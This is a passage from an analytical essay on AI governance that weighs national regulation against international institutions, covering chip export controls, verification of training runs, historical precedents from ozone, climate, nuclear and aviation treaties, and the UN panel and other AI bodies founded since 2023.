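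The evidence that governments are copying the EU is weaker. CSIS found four duties that appear in both the EU code and the American state bills: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. American legislators may have written down what companies were already willing to do, as the EU may have, rather than copied the EU. 20 AI companies had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the EU published its Act. The American bills also leave out much of what is distinctive about the EU's approach, such as its attention to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

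Chatham House concludes that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have followed the EU have instead moved away from strict regulation or prioritized relations with the United States or China. The EU's decision to postpone its own rules for high-risk AI probably did not help persuade them.

The United States may also punish the EU for enforcing its rules. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The EU can still decide what companies sell to Europeans, but it cannot count on other governments to follow, and a country with a much smaller market has less bargaining power.

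### How far control of chips reaches

A few states can affect AI development abroad more directly by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and only a handful of companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

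*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs use a lot of electricity and equipment, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people the chips. They can also measure computation, which roughly indicates what a model can do.

The controls are less effective once a chip has left the factory. Ansari points out that they rely on governments being able to check who ends up with a chip and how it is used, but give them no way to do so. A buyer in a permitted country can resell chips to someone in a restricted one. A restricted company may be able to rent computing power from a foreign cloud provider or combine many weaker chips.

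Better algorithms or Chinese-made chips could weaken the controls further, as Belfield and Ball recognized. Someone who copies a finished model also avoids the cost of training it. The American government tried to control finished models more directly in June 2026 by barring foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but it could not have barred them from a model people had already downloaded.

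Chip controls let a few states slow a rival's AI development for a time. They do not reduce risks from those states' own developers, and most countries cannot slow a rival this way. Even the United States needs help from other countries that make chipmaking equipment, although it has arranged this without creating a new institution.

### Uses within a country and development at the frontier

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, as many already do, but cannot stop increasingly capable systems from being developed around the world. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary of energy for science, argues that people who want to "regulate AI" confuse regulating its use with limiting its development. He thinks that success with rules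 on use has given people false confidence about limits on development.

The distinction holds for most of the laws described above, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models fall partly on each side. The EU can make an American company test a model before selling it in Europe and can remove the model from the European market, but it cannot stop the company from training and using the model in Texas.

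Sorting particular risks in this way gives roughly the following picture:

| Risk | What a country can do alone | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions on jobs, loans or benefits | Set rules for employers, lenders and its own agencies | Very little |
| Sexual deepfakes | Punish users and make platforms remove images | Anonymous users abroad and downloaded image models |
| AI-enabled fraud | Require safeguards from banks and AI suppliers | Criminals in countries that will not prosecute them |
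| Cyberattacks | Secure important software and test models sold there | Attackers using models from elsewhere |
| Engineered pathogens | Test its own developers' models and control dangerous materials | An outbreak that starts abroad |
| Loss of control of a frontier system | Regulate its own developers | Developers in other countries |

The risks near the top of the table, which governments can best handle alone, also have the most documented harm. This supports the national-first view, because governments know most about these risks. The risks lower down are less certain but could be far worse, and the international-first view is strongest for these risks.

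Koonin gives two reasons besides verification for doubting that states would limit frontier development: they fear falling behind a rival, and AI, unlike nuclear weapons, helps doctors, farmers and teachers, who would object to losing it. Like McBride and Thierer, he expects authoritarian governments to treat an agreement as optional.

He still supports narrow agreements where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. His candidates are autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI designed to develop biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) also favors separate agreements on particular problems, starting with armed conflict, because countries may find it easier to agree when they have less to bargain over.

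### Why limits on development are harder to check

A national regulator can investigate whether a bank's lending software is biased because the bank is in the country, rejected applicants can complain, and a court can order the bank to hand over its records. A government has none of these advantages when it tries to find out whether a rival is secretly training a frontier model.

Koonin, like McBride and Thierer, contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where satellites and air samples can help detect the large plants that weapons require. Biological weapons are harder to find, but some still leave traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. He argues that AI provides nothing equivalent, because a model is a file that someone can copy in seconds, and a training run on rented computers looks the same to an outsider as a weather simulation.

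The largest training runs can be detected. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. Even BLOOM, a 2022 language model that is tiny by today's standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Cloud companies also record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy.

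But that result came from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested whether a developer could disguise its work or split it among several companies. Electricity use alone does not show whether a data center is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. A large data center is therefore fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to prove what is happening inside. Koonin's point also holds for smaller models and for copies of a model after training.

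Checks would be more reliable if the chips had meters to count their calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that could help, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, that would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to get the meters into every advanced chip.

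Ansari suggests aiming for meters that show when someone has tampered with them, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than meters that are impossible to defeat. An inspector who found a broken seal would have grounds to ask what the owner had done.

A country can adopt rules on how AI is used without verifying what happens abroad. It can also require its own developers to keep records and admit inspectors, as Koonin recommends for the United States. He is right that domestic inspection cannot show what foreign developers are doing, so a treaty that limits training needs far better verification than a domestic reporting law does.

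### Few developers, mostly under two governments

Very few nations or institutions can build the most capable AI models, although Koonin writes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are developing frontier AI. Chatham House finds that the companies behind frontier AI are overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Those agreements are voluntary, but Congress could make testing compulsory for all five companies with a single law.

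Koonin warns that a company that disliked such a law could move abroad. A small software company could do that easily, but a frontier developer would need enormous data centers there, filled with chips whose export the United States controls. The developer might instead release its models openly, but a law could regulate open release in advance.

This reply considerably weakens the case for a global regulator. If two governments have authority over most frontier developers, they could limit development through their own laws and an understanding with each other, without waiting for nearly 200 countries to agree on an institution. Other countries could join later.

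Neither the United States nor China will necessarily act. The two-country example describes their position quite well, except that each also fears the other's gains. Like Leicht, Chatham House expects the United States to refuse international limits and China to refuse outside inspection of its models. Just Security argues that those with the most leverage over AI are the least interested in regulating it.

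A two-country deal would also become less effective over time. Developers elsewhere learn from published research and improve openly available models, so a capability that only the leading companies have today may be widely available later. Limiting the leaders would give everyone else time to prepare, but how much is very uncertain.

### Preparing for harm from abroad

A country with no influence over Washington or Beijing can still reduce the harm it suffers from foreign AI. Koonin wants governments to put more effort into defense, for example by protecting power grids and other essential services from AI-assisted attacks. In the two-country example, this would reduce the harm of 2 that arrives from abroad, whatever the other country decided. A hospital with secure software is safer from all attackers, even those using AI models unknown to its government.

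Defense works less well against a pathogen, which can spread before anyone recognizes it. Koonin points to the companies that make DNA to order. A government can require domestic companies to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but a buyer they refuse can try a company abroad. New AI tools may also design sequences not on any list. Countries would therefore gain from adopting the same checks and updating them together, and each could start with the companies it already regulates.

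## Which came first for ozone, climate, nuclear energy and aviation

Suleyman and Schmidt took their model from climate policy, and people who want AI inspections usually take theirs from nuclear energy. In both fields, governments tried other things before founding the body that people now want to copy. Ozone and aviation are also useful cases because their treaties have worked unusually well.

National rules, joint assessments by scientists from several countries, and binding limits agreed between governments came in a different order for each of the four cases: ozone, climate, nuclear energy and aviation.

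### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They based the prediction on chemistry, and nobody had yet observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer.

Some governments acted on the chemists' hypothesis anyway. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later, two federal agencies proposed a phase-out. In January 1978 Sweden became the first country to announce a ban, according to EarthSky, and US agencies issued their own ban that March. American manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most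 sprays on October 15, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

The American ban reduced CFC use in sprays by about 95 percent, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). The ban probably did not cause all of that reduction. Companies such as SC Johnson had already switched to other gases and advertised the change, and emissions from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Meanwhile, CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents grew, and by 1985 total American use was higher than before 1974.

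EPA uses a version of the coordination argument to explain why a treaty was necessary. CFCs from all countries mix in the atmosphere, so growth elsewhere could quickly offset cuts by a few countries. That is correct, but the American ban's narrow scope was also a large part of the problem. Growth in domestic uses it didn't cover had offset the American cuts, and the government could have limited those uses without a treaty. In 1978 EPA expected to decide the following year whether to do so.

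International scientific work began at about the same time as the bans. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, issued a warning in 1975. NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* reports that representatives of 32 countries met in Washington in March 1977 and adopted a 21-point research plan, the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* also dates the plan to 1977, though a short history from UNEP, the UN's environment program, gives 1976. The plan did not limit CFCs, but it led to a committee that met regularly until the mid-1980s, where scientists debated the evidence and companies challenged it.

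Negotiations on an ozone treaty started in January 1982. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research but, as UNEP notes, did not require them to control anything. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and then required countries to halve them by the end of the 1990s. The protocol's preamble, published by UNEP, refers to control measures that countries had "already" taken at national and regional levels.

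The early bans showed that companies could make sprays without CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that European manufacturers kept denying that alternatives were available, even though European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs after the ban. European companies obeyed the American rule in America but kept using CFCs at home for years, which also shows how limited a Brussels Effect can be.

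The treaty extended controls to almost all the main producers and threatened countries outside it with trade barriers. From 1990 it also paid developing countries to switch to substitutes. National action continued to strengthen the treaty. In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would speed up its phase-out and asked other countries to do the same. That November the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 1996, except for essential uses. By 2017, Andersen and colleagues report, countries had phased out 99 percent of the substances the treaty controlled. Some of these researchers helped run the treaty, so they are not neutral, but few people dispute its success.

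Ozone is the best historical case for national action before a treaty, though it also supports having the treaty. It offers little support for waiting for scientific consensus, because the first bans came about a decade before researchers had strong evidence of the damage.

### Climate

The IPCC built on years of earlier assessments, which is why Roberts doubted that AI was ready for such a panel. A world climate conference in 1979 led to a series of workshops in Villach, Austria. At the 1985 workshop, scientists agreed that the first half of the 21st century could bring more warming than humans had ever experienced.

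The first body to follow was a small expert group, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. In July 1986 the WMO, UNEP and an international council of scientists each nominated two of its six members. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) reports that Bert Bolin, a member, later said the group had "no money and no muscle". An observer compared its members to private consultants. The US Department of Energy had already rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it.

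This small group of experts was more like the IPAIS proposal than the IPCC was, but it had little influence. Bolin, who later chaired the IPCC, argued that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

The United States proposed an intergovernmental body partly because its own agencies disagreed. In 1983 one American assessment had recommended waiting for more evidence, while another had warned of a possible catastrophe. The WMO took up the proposal in 1987, and the IPCC was running by November 1988. Skodvin suggests in *Origin and Design* that the United States also wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions. It chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses, and reportedly used the position to argue that nothing further was urgent. Involving governments made the panel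 harder to ignore, but also allowed a reluctant government to slow progress.

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in June 1992. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations, said the talks would "definitely not" have succeeded without the panel. Ripert had also worked within the IPCC, but the timing fits his account. The panel later also contributed a common method for countries to count their emissions, which is needed to compare their progress.

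But the convention set no binding limits on emissions. Governments added limits for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC, judged in 1997 that the panel's influence had been "largely symbolic". It had kept governments concerned about the climate but had done much less to shape what they did next.

A few countries acted before the convention. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991. Most national climate laws came much later. Carbon Pulse's *Number of national climate laws doubled since 2009* reports 54 in 1997, nine years after the IPCC's founding, and 804 by the end of 2014.

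These laws seem to have had some effect. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* compares 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. Each new law was associated with a fall of 0.78 percent in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output during its first three years, and 1.79 percent after that. Acts of parliament in countries with a strong rule of law accounted for most of this fall. Some of these countries might have cut emissions without the laws. Total emissions can also rise while emissions per unit of output fall, and the world still emits far more carbon dioxide than it did in 1988.

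An authoritative panel probably helped governments reach a climate treaty, but it was not enough to produce action. Burning less fuel was expensive and politically difficult even for governments that accepted the science. Ozone scientists had managed with simpler assessments and much less government involvement. Agrawala argues that this approach would not have worked for climate change, partly because climate change is so closely tied to energy and land use. AI also affects many parts of the economy, so it may be closer to climate change in this respect.

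The IPCC was also slow. In 1994 the chair of the treaty talks complained that a workshop he needed in April had moved to October. The panel later introduced shorter papers that took about six months. An AI panel would need to produce such papers from the start.

### Nuclear energy

In 1946 the United States pursued international control and national law at the same time. On June 14 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. On August 1 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the American program under a civilian commission and severely restricted sharing nuclear information, even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

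*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several discuss why the Baruch Plan failed. Cold War tension, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics all played a part. According to one work, by Boudreaux and others, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The United States already knew how to make a bomb, and other countries would have had to give up trying to learn.

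The American law worked better, but only at home, where it gave the government firm control over nuclear work. It could not protect the American monopoly, since Soviet spies had already got through the Manhattan Project's security. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, now cut off from American research, tested its own in 1952.

The IAEA came into being in July 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology and Congress loosened the 1946 law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, opened for signature in July 1968, so the agency existed for eleven years before governments agreed on its most important job. Supporters of the international-first view could fairly cite this as evidence that a modest agency can build up staff and experience, then take on more when governments are ready.

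However, the agency did not make them ready. In Boudreaux's account, the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, which five had tested by then. An AI agency founded early might also have to wait until the United States and China see a common danger.

### Aviation

Early flight involved little scientific uncertainty, since anyone could see that aircraft crashed and crossed borders. But governments could not agree on whether foreign aircraft had a right to enter their airspace, and a 1910 conference in Paris ended without settling the question.

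National rules followed almost immediately. In 1911 Britain passed a law that let the government ban flying over certain areas to protect the public, and Connecticut began requiring pilots to be licensed. Both laws were narrow, and the First World War soon changed how governments thought about airspace.

The Paris Convention of October 13, 1919, declared that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. It set common rules for registering aircraft, certifying their safety and licensing pilots, and created a permanent international commission. Britain had introduced detailed civil flying regulations in the spring of 1919, and it passed a law in 1920 to put the convention into effect.

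The order was different again in the United States. It signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, and had no federal system for licensing pilots and aircraft until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aircraft manufacturers had lobbied for that law because crashes were frightening away customers. In 1928 the United States signed a separate convention in Havana with other countries in the Americas.

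The Chicago Convention of December 7, 1944, replaced both the Paris and Havana agreements and led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which began work in 1947. By then, governments had about 25 years of experience with international air rules and could keep the parts that worked. Other countries went ahead without the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the Chicago conference and did not join the organization until 1970.

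The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and national authorities apply them. Under the Chicago Convention, each country recognizes another's safety certificates as long as these meet the minimum standards, so an airline doesn't need a new certificate for every country it flies to. A country that departs from a standard has to tell the organization. The network of AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues propose would need a similar arrangement.

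In aviation, national and international rules developed together for decades, and each built on the other. For example, a country has good reason to recognize another country's aircraft certificate only if a competent national authority has inspected the aircraft. This history gives little support to the idea that one level has to come first.

### Agreements on warships and Iran

Governments have sometimes agreed to limits quickly once a cost or danger was plain. In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. As Leicht recounts, Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. As with the American spray ban, activity shifted to what the rule left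 out, and the navies built more cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 restricted Iran's production of nuclear material in return for relief from sanctions. China and Russia backed it along with the United States and European powers, despite their other disagreements. IAEA inspectors could check compliance because the agency already had the staff and methods, which a new body would have taken years to build. The deal still depended on governments continuing to support it, and the United States withdrew in 2018.

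### The four sequences compared

| | What people knew early on | Early national rules | Early international work | Main treaties and bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A prediction from chemistry (1974) | Oregon's ban, 1975<br>Swedish and US bans, announced 1978 | World Plan of Action, 1977 | Vienna Convention, 1985 (no limits)<br>Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Climate | Warming was likely, but its size was uncertain | Carbon taxes in Finland (1990), Norway and Sweden (1991) | World conference, 1979<br>Villach workshop, 1985 | IPCC, 1988<br>UN convention, 1992 (no binding limits)<br>Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
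| Nuclear energy | The bomb's power was obvious from 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | IAEA, 1957<br>Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Aviation | Crashes and border crossings were obvious | British and Connecticut laws, 1911<br>US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Paris conference, 1910 (no agreement) | Paris Convention, 1919<br>Chicago Convention, 1944 |

Which came first depends on which steps we count, so someone could choose the cases and steps that give the answer they want. If the World Plan of Action counts as the start of international ozone policy, international action came a year before the American ban. If only binding limits count, national rules came first by about nine years.

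But in all four cases, some countries wrote rules before governments had agreed on the main treaty. In climate policy, even the early carbon taxes came after the IPCC was founded, and most national laws came much later. Climate policy has also been the least successful of the four at controlling the danger. The delay may not be the reason, since replacing fossil fuels is much harder than replacing the gas in aerosol cans.

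### Why four cases cannot settle the question

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of whether national rules or international institutions came first. The Montreal Protocol may have worked because of the earlier national bans, but CFCs also had affordable substitutes, few companies made them, and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica alarmed the public while governments were negotiating. We cannot know whether governments would still have signed without the American ban.

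People also chose these cases knowing how they turned out. Most are famous because a treaty or a major institution eventually appeared, which makes international agreement look like the natural outcome. Medicines rarely feature in this debate, although national agencies have licensed them for decades without a global licensing body.

AI is also developing much faster. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, more than three times as long as ChatGPT has existed. If an AI treaty took that long, it would probably regulate systems that nobody used anymore. This is a reason to doubt that governments can repeat the ozone sequence, in which national bans came first and a treaty filled their gaps later.

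Hatz also finds that researchers often point to private control of AI as a difference from nuclear energy. Governments ran the early nuclear programs, whereas companies build most frontier AI. This difference matters less for the other cases. Only five companies, all private, made bulk CFCs in the United States in 1978, and the government regulated them without much trouble once it decided to. The number of companies to regulate may matter more than who owns them.

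AI is harder to inspect than nuclear energy, as Koonin argued, and harder than CFCs, which regulators could count as they left the factory. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. In a work that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

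Governments also lack a shared view of how dangerous AI is. They agreed after Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were destructive, and the Baruch Plan still failed.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison despite these differences because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed plans, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz's review may overstate how useful the comparison is, because it left out works that made no recommendations for AI. It would probably have excluded a researcher who studied nuclear history and concluded that it held no lessons for AI.

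The warnings are still useful even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb. The Baruch Plan asked other countries to accept limits while the United States was ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Belfield's proposal would reserve advanced chips for members of an agency that would probably exclude China, so it could meet the same objection.

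## What the international bodies created since 2023 have done

Since October 2023, governments have created enough international AI bodies to test some of the claims made then. The test is partial because the bodies are young and nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. But Suleyman and Schmidt expected that experts could produce a joint assessment and that companies would voluntarily report to those experts, and three years is long enough to see some of the results.

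| Body | Purpose | Who takes part | Main output | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarize the science on the risks of general-purpose AI | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Advise |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Develop shared ways to test models | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint tests | Compare methods and results |
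| Council of Europe convention | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries that ratify it | A treaty, opened for signature in September 2024 | Bind those countries |
| UN Scientific Panel | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | 40 experts | A preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief in September | Advise |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss AI governance | All UN members, companies and civil society | The Geneva meeting and a summary by its co-chairs | Host discussion |
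| World AI Cooperation Organization | Spread access to AI and promote cooperation | 38 founding members | A founding agreement, signed in July 2026 | Organize training, research and work on standards |

### An expert report and a network of testers

Yoshua Bengio and his team decide what goes into the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts but cannot veto a finding. The team published an interim report in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, without the line-by-line government approval that IPCC summaries require. In late 2025 it added two shorter updates because AI models were changing too fast for a yearly report.

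This is the closest anyone has come to the panel that the IPAIS signatories wanted. It is narrow, experts run it, and it does not recommend policies. But governments can easily ignore findings they never agreed to, a weakness Bert Bolin also saw in the small climate group that preceded the IPCC.

The network of national AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In a first trial, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A global inspectorate would have to solve this problem before it could accuse anyone of breaking a limit.

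In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American institute had already done. It also describes the work fairly well, since countries can agree on how to measure a capability even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

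The network is small. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 international AI bodies and documents and gave the network the lowest score for breadth of membership. That follows from its purpose, because a country with no testing institute has little to contribute to joint tests.

### A treaty that depends on national law

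The Council of Europe's convention on AI was the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Negotiations started in 2022, before the IPAIS proposal, and included countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU were among those that signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature.

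Countries that sign the convention are not bound by it until they ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified. Each country then has to adopt or maintain laws and other measures that make the use of AI consistent with human rights. The rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a country can apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks in some other way. National security activities are exempt.

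The treaty mostly requires countries to have national rules and leaves them considerable freedom over the content. A parliament that already has suitable laws could find ratification fairly easy, while others would have to write new ones. Supporters of starting with international institutions could correctly reply that the treaty still came before most countries' AI laws and set out what those laws should protect. The treaty therefore gives little support to the view that one level must be finished before the other starts.

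### How the UN chose 40 experts

At a UN summit in September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel. They then spent almost a year negotiating the details. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

The resolution directed the Panel to bring together existing research and publish one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel's scope excludes military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can have the same nationality or employer, and none can work for the UN.

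More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. The secretary-general proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The resolution creating the Panel had passed by consensus six months earlier, so the American position had hardened, or at least become more public. The objection did not stop the Panel, because summarizing research requires very little US support.

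The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on March 3, held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April, and published its first report on July 1. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. Its scope is much wider than that of the safety panel proposed in 2023.

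The Panel wrote its report in four months, which is extremely fast for a UN document. That allowed it to report before the Global Dialogue met on July 6, but left little time for outside scientists to find mistakes. The Panel called the report preliminary, which seems right. The next one should be a better test, since the Panel will have had most of a year to write it.

### Science and politics on the Panel

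Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that a panel like the UN's has to satisfy both governments and scientists. Governments trust an assessment more if they helped choose its questions and it reflects conditions in their countries. Scientists need to be free to publish findings that governments dislike. The panel loses credibility if governments control it too much, but its work can become irrelevant to policymakers if it has too little contact with them.

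The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity handle this by having governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while experts judge the evidence. Biodiversity assessments take about three years and climate assessments six or seven. The UN Scientific Panel has to report every year, so it could not copy these procedures.

Oweke recounts that developing countries asked for a limited role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Those four cannot outvote the other 36, and without anyone from industry, the Panel would know less about how companies build frontier models. But much of the Panel's work depends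 on who drafts which chapter, so the number matters less than whether members disclose their interests and stay out of topics that affect their employers.

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. They limited UN staff to administrative support and drew that support from several agencies instead of giving the job to the UN's technology office.

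Oweke's most practical criticism is that the resolution left out how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for vague wording. At the IPCC, all member states meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The gap is real, though it may look larger to Oweke than to a scientist on the Panel, because he negotiated for the side that had wanted more government involvement. The Panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and these receive less scientific scrutiny. It used one in September to address loss of control, about as contentious a subject as it could have chosen.

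### The argument over a definition

Eryk Salvaggio's objection, published by Tech Policy Press, is to the Panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio traces how official definitions have changed:

- In 2019 the OECD described a system that works toward "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy.
- In 2023 the OECD removed both phrases. Objectives could now be "explicit or implicit".
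- The EU's AI Act of 2024 followed the new OECD wording closely but restored "designed".
- The Panel's 2026 definition leaves out design and objectives altogether, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act".

On this account, each version except the EU's left out more of the role people play. Salvaggio expects the omission to carry over into policy, because governments use the UN's assessment as a reference. The criticism is partly about language that makes software sound like a person. For example, the phrase "learn from experience" treats data as something the system has lived through.

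The AI Act is a good reason to doubt that the wording matters this much. Its definition does not mention human-defined objectives either, yet separate clauses on responsibility put duties on the companies that supply AI systems and allow fines of millions of euros. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the Panel says elsewhere in its report that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm.

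A more serious complaint from Salvaggio is that the Panel's case studies tend to use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. If that is right, a minister could get a distorted idea of which systems to regulate. The Panel could fix this in its next report by discussing the benefits and harms of each kind of system together.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

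The United Nations presents the Global Dialogue as a place where all governments can discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Governments do not negotiate binding rules there. The themes include safe and trustworthy AI, open-source software, and help for countries that lack computing power or skills.

The first meeting, on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). That is six times as many countries as signed the Bletchley Declaration. Many governments absent from Bletchley could now state their views. Their earlier exclusion was a large part of the complaint that Bremmer, Schaake and their colleagues made in 2023.

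Governments did not agree on much. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. An omission from a short speech is weak evidence of a government's position, and Japan has supported human rights language in other forums. But EJIL: Talk! also found that the statements contained very little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. Governments came closest to agreeing on access to AI technology and the ability to govern it.

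The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the summary identifies areas of broad agreement and remaining gaps. Protecting children from AI-related harm was a prominent recurring theme. The co-chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", a claim few supporters of national rules would dispute.

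The second Dialogue will meet in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due in time for it. New co-chairs will be expected to work toward "common understandings" on the most important subjects. This will be harder than summarizing speeches, because wording that nearly 200 governments can agree on is usually vague.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*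 (Fudan University, 2026).

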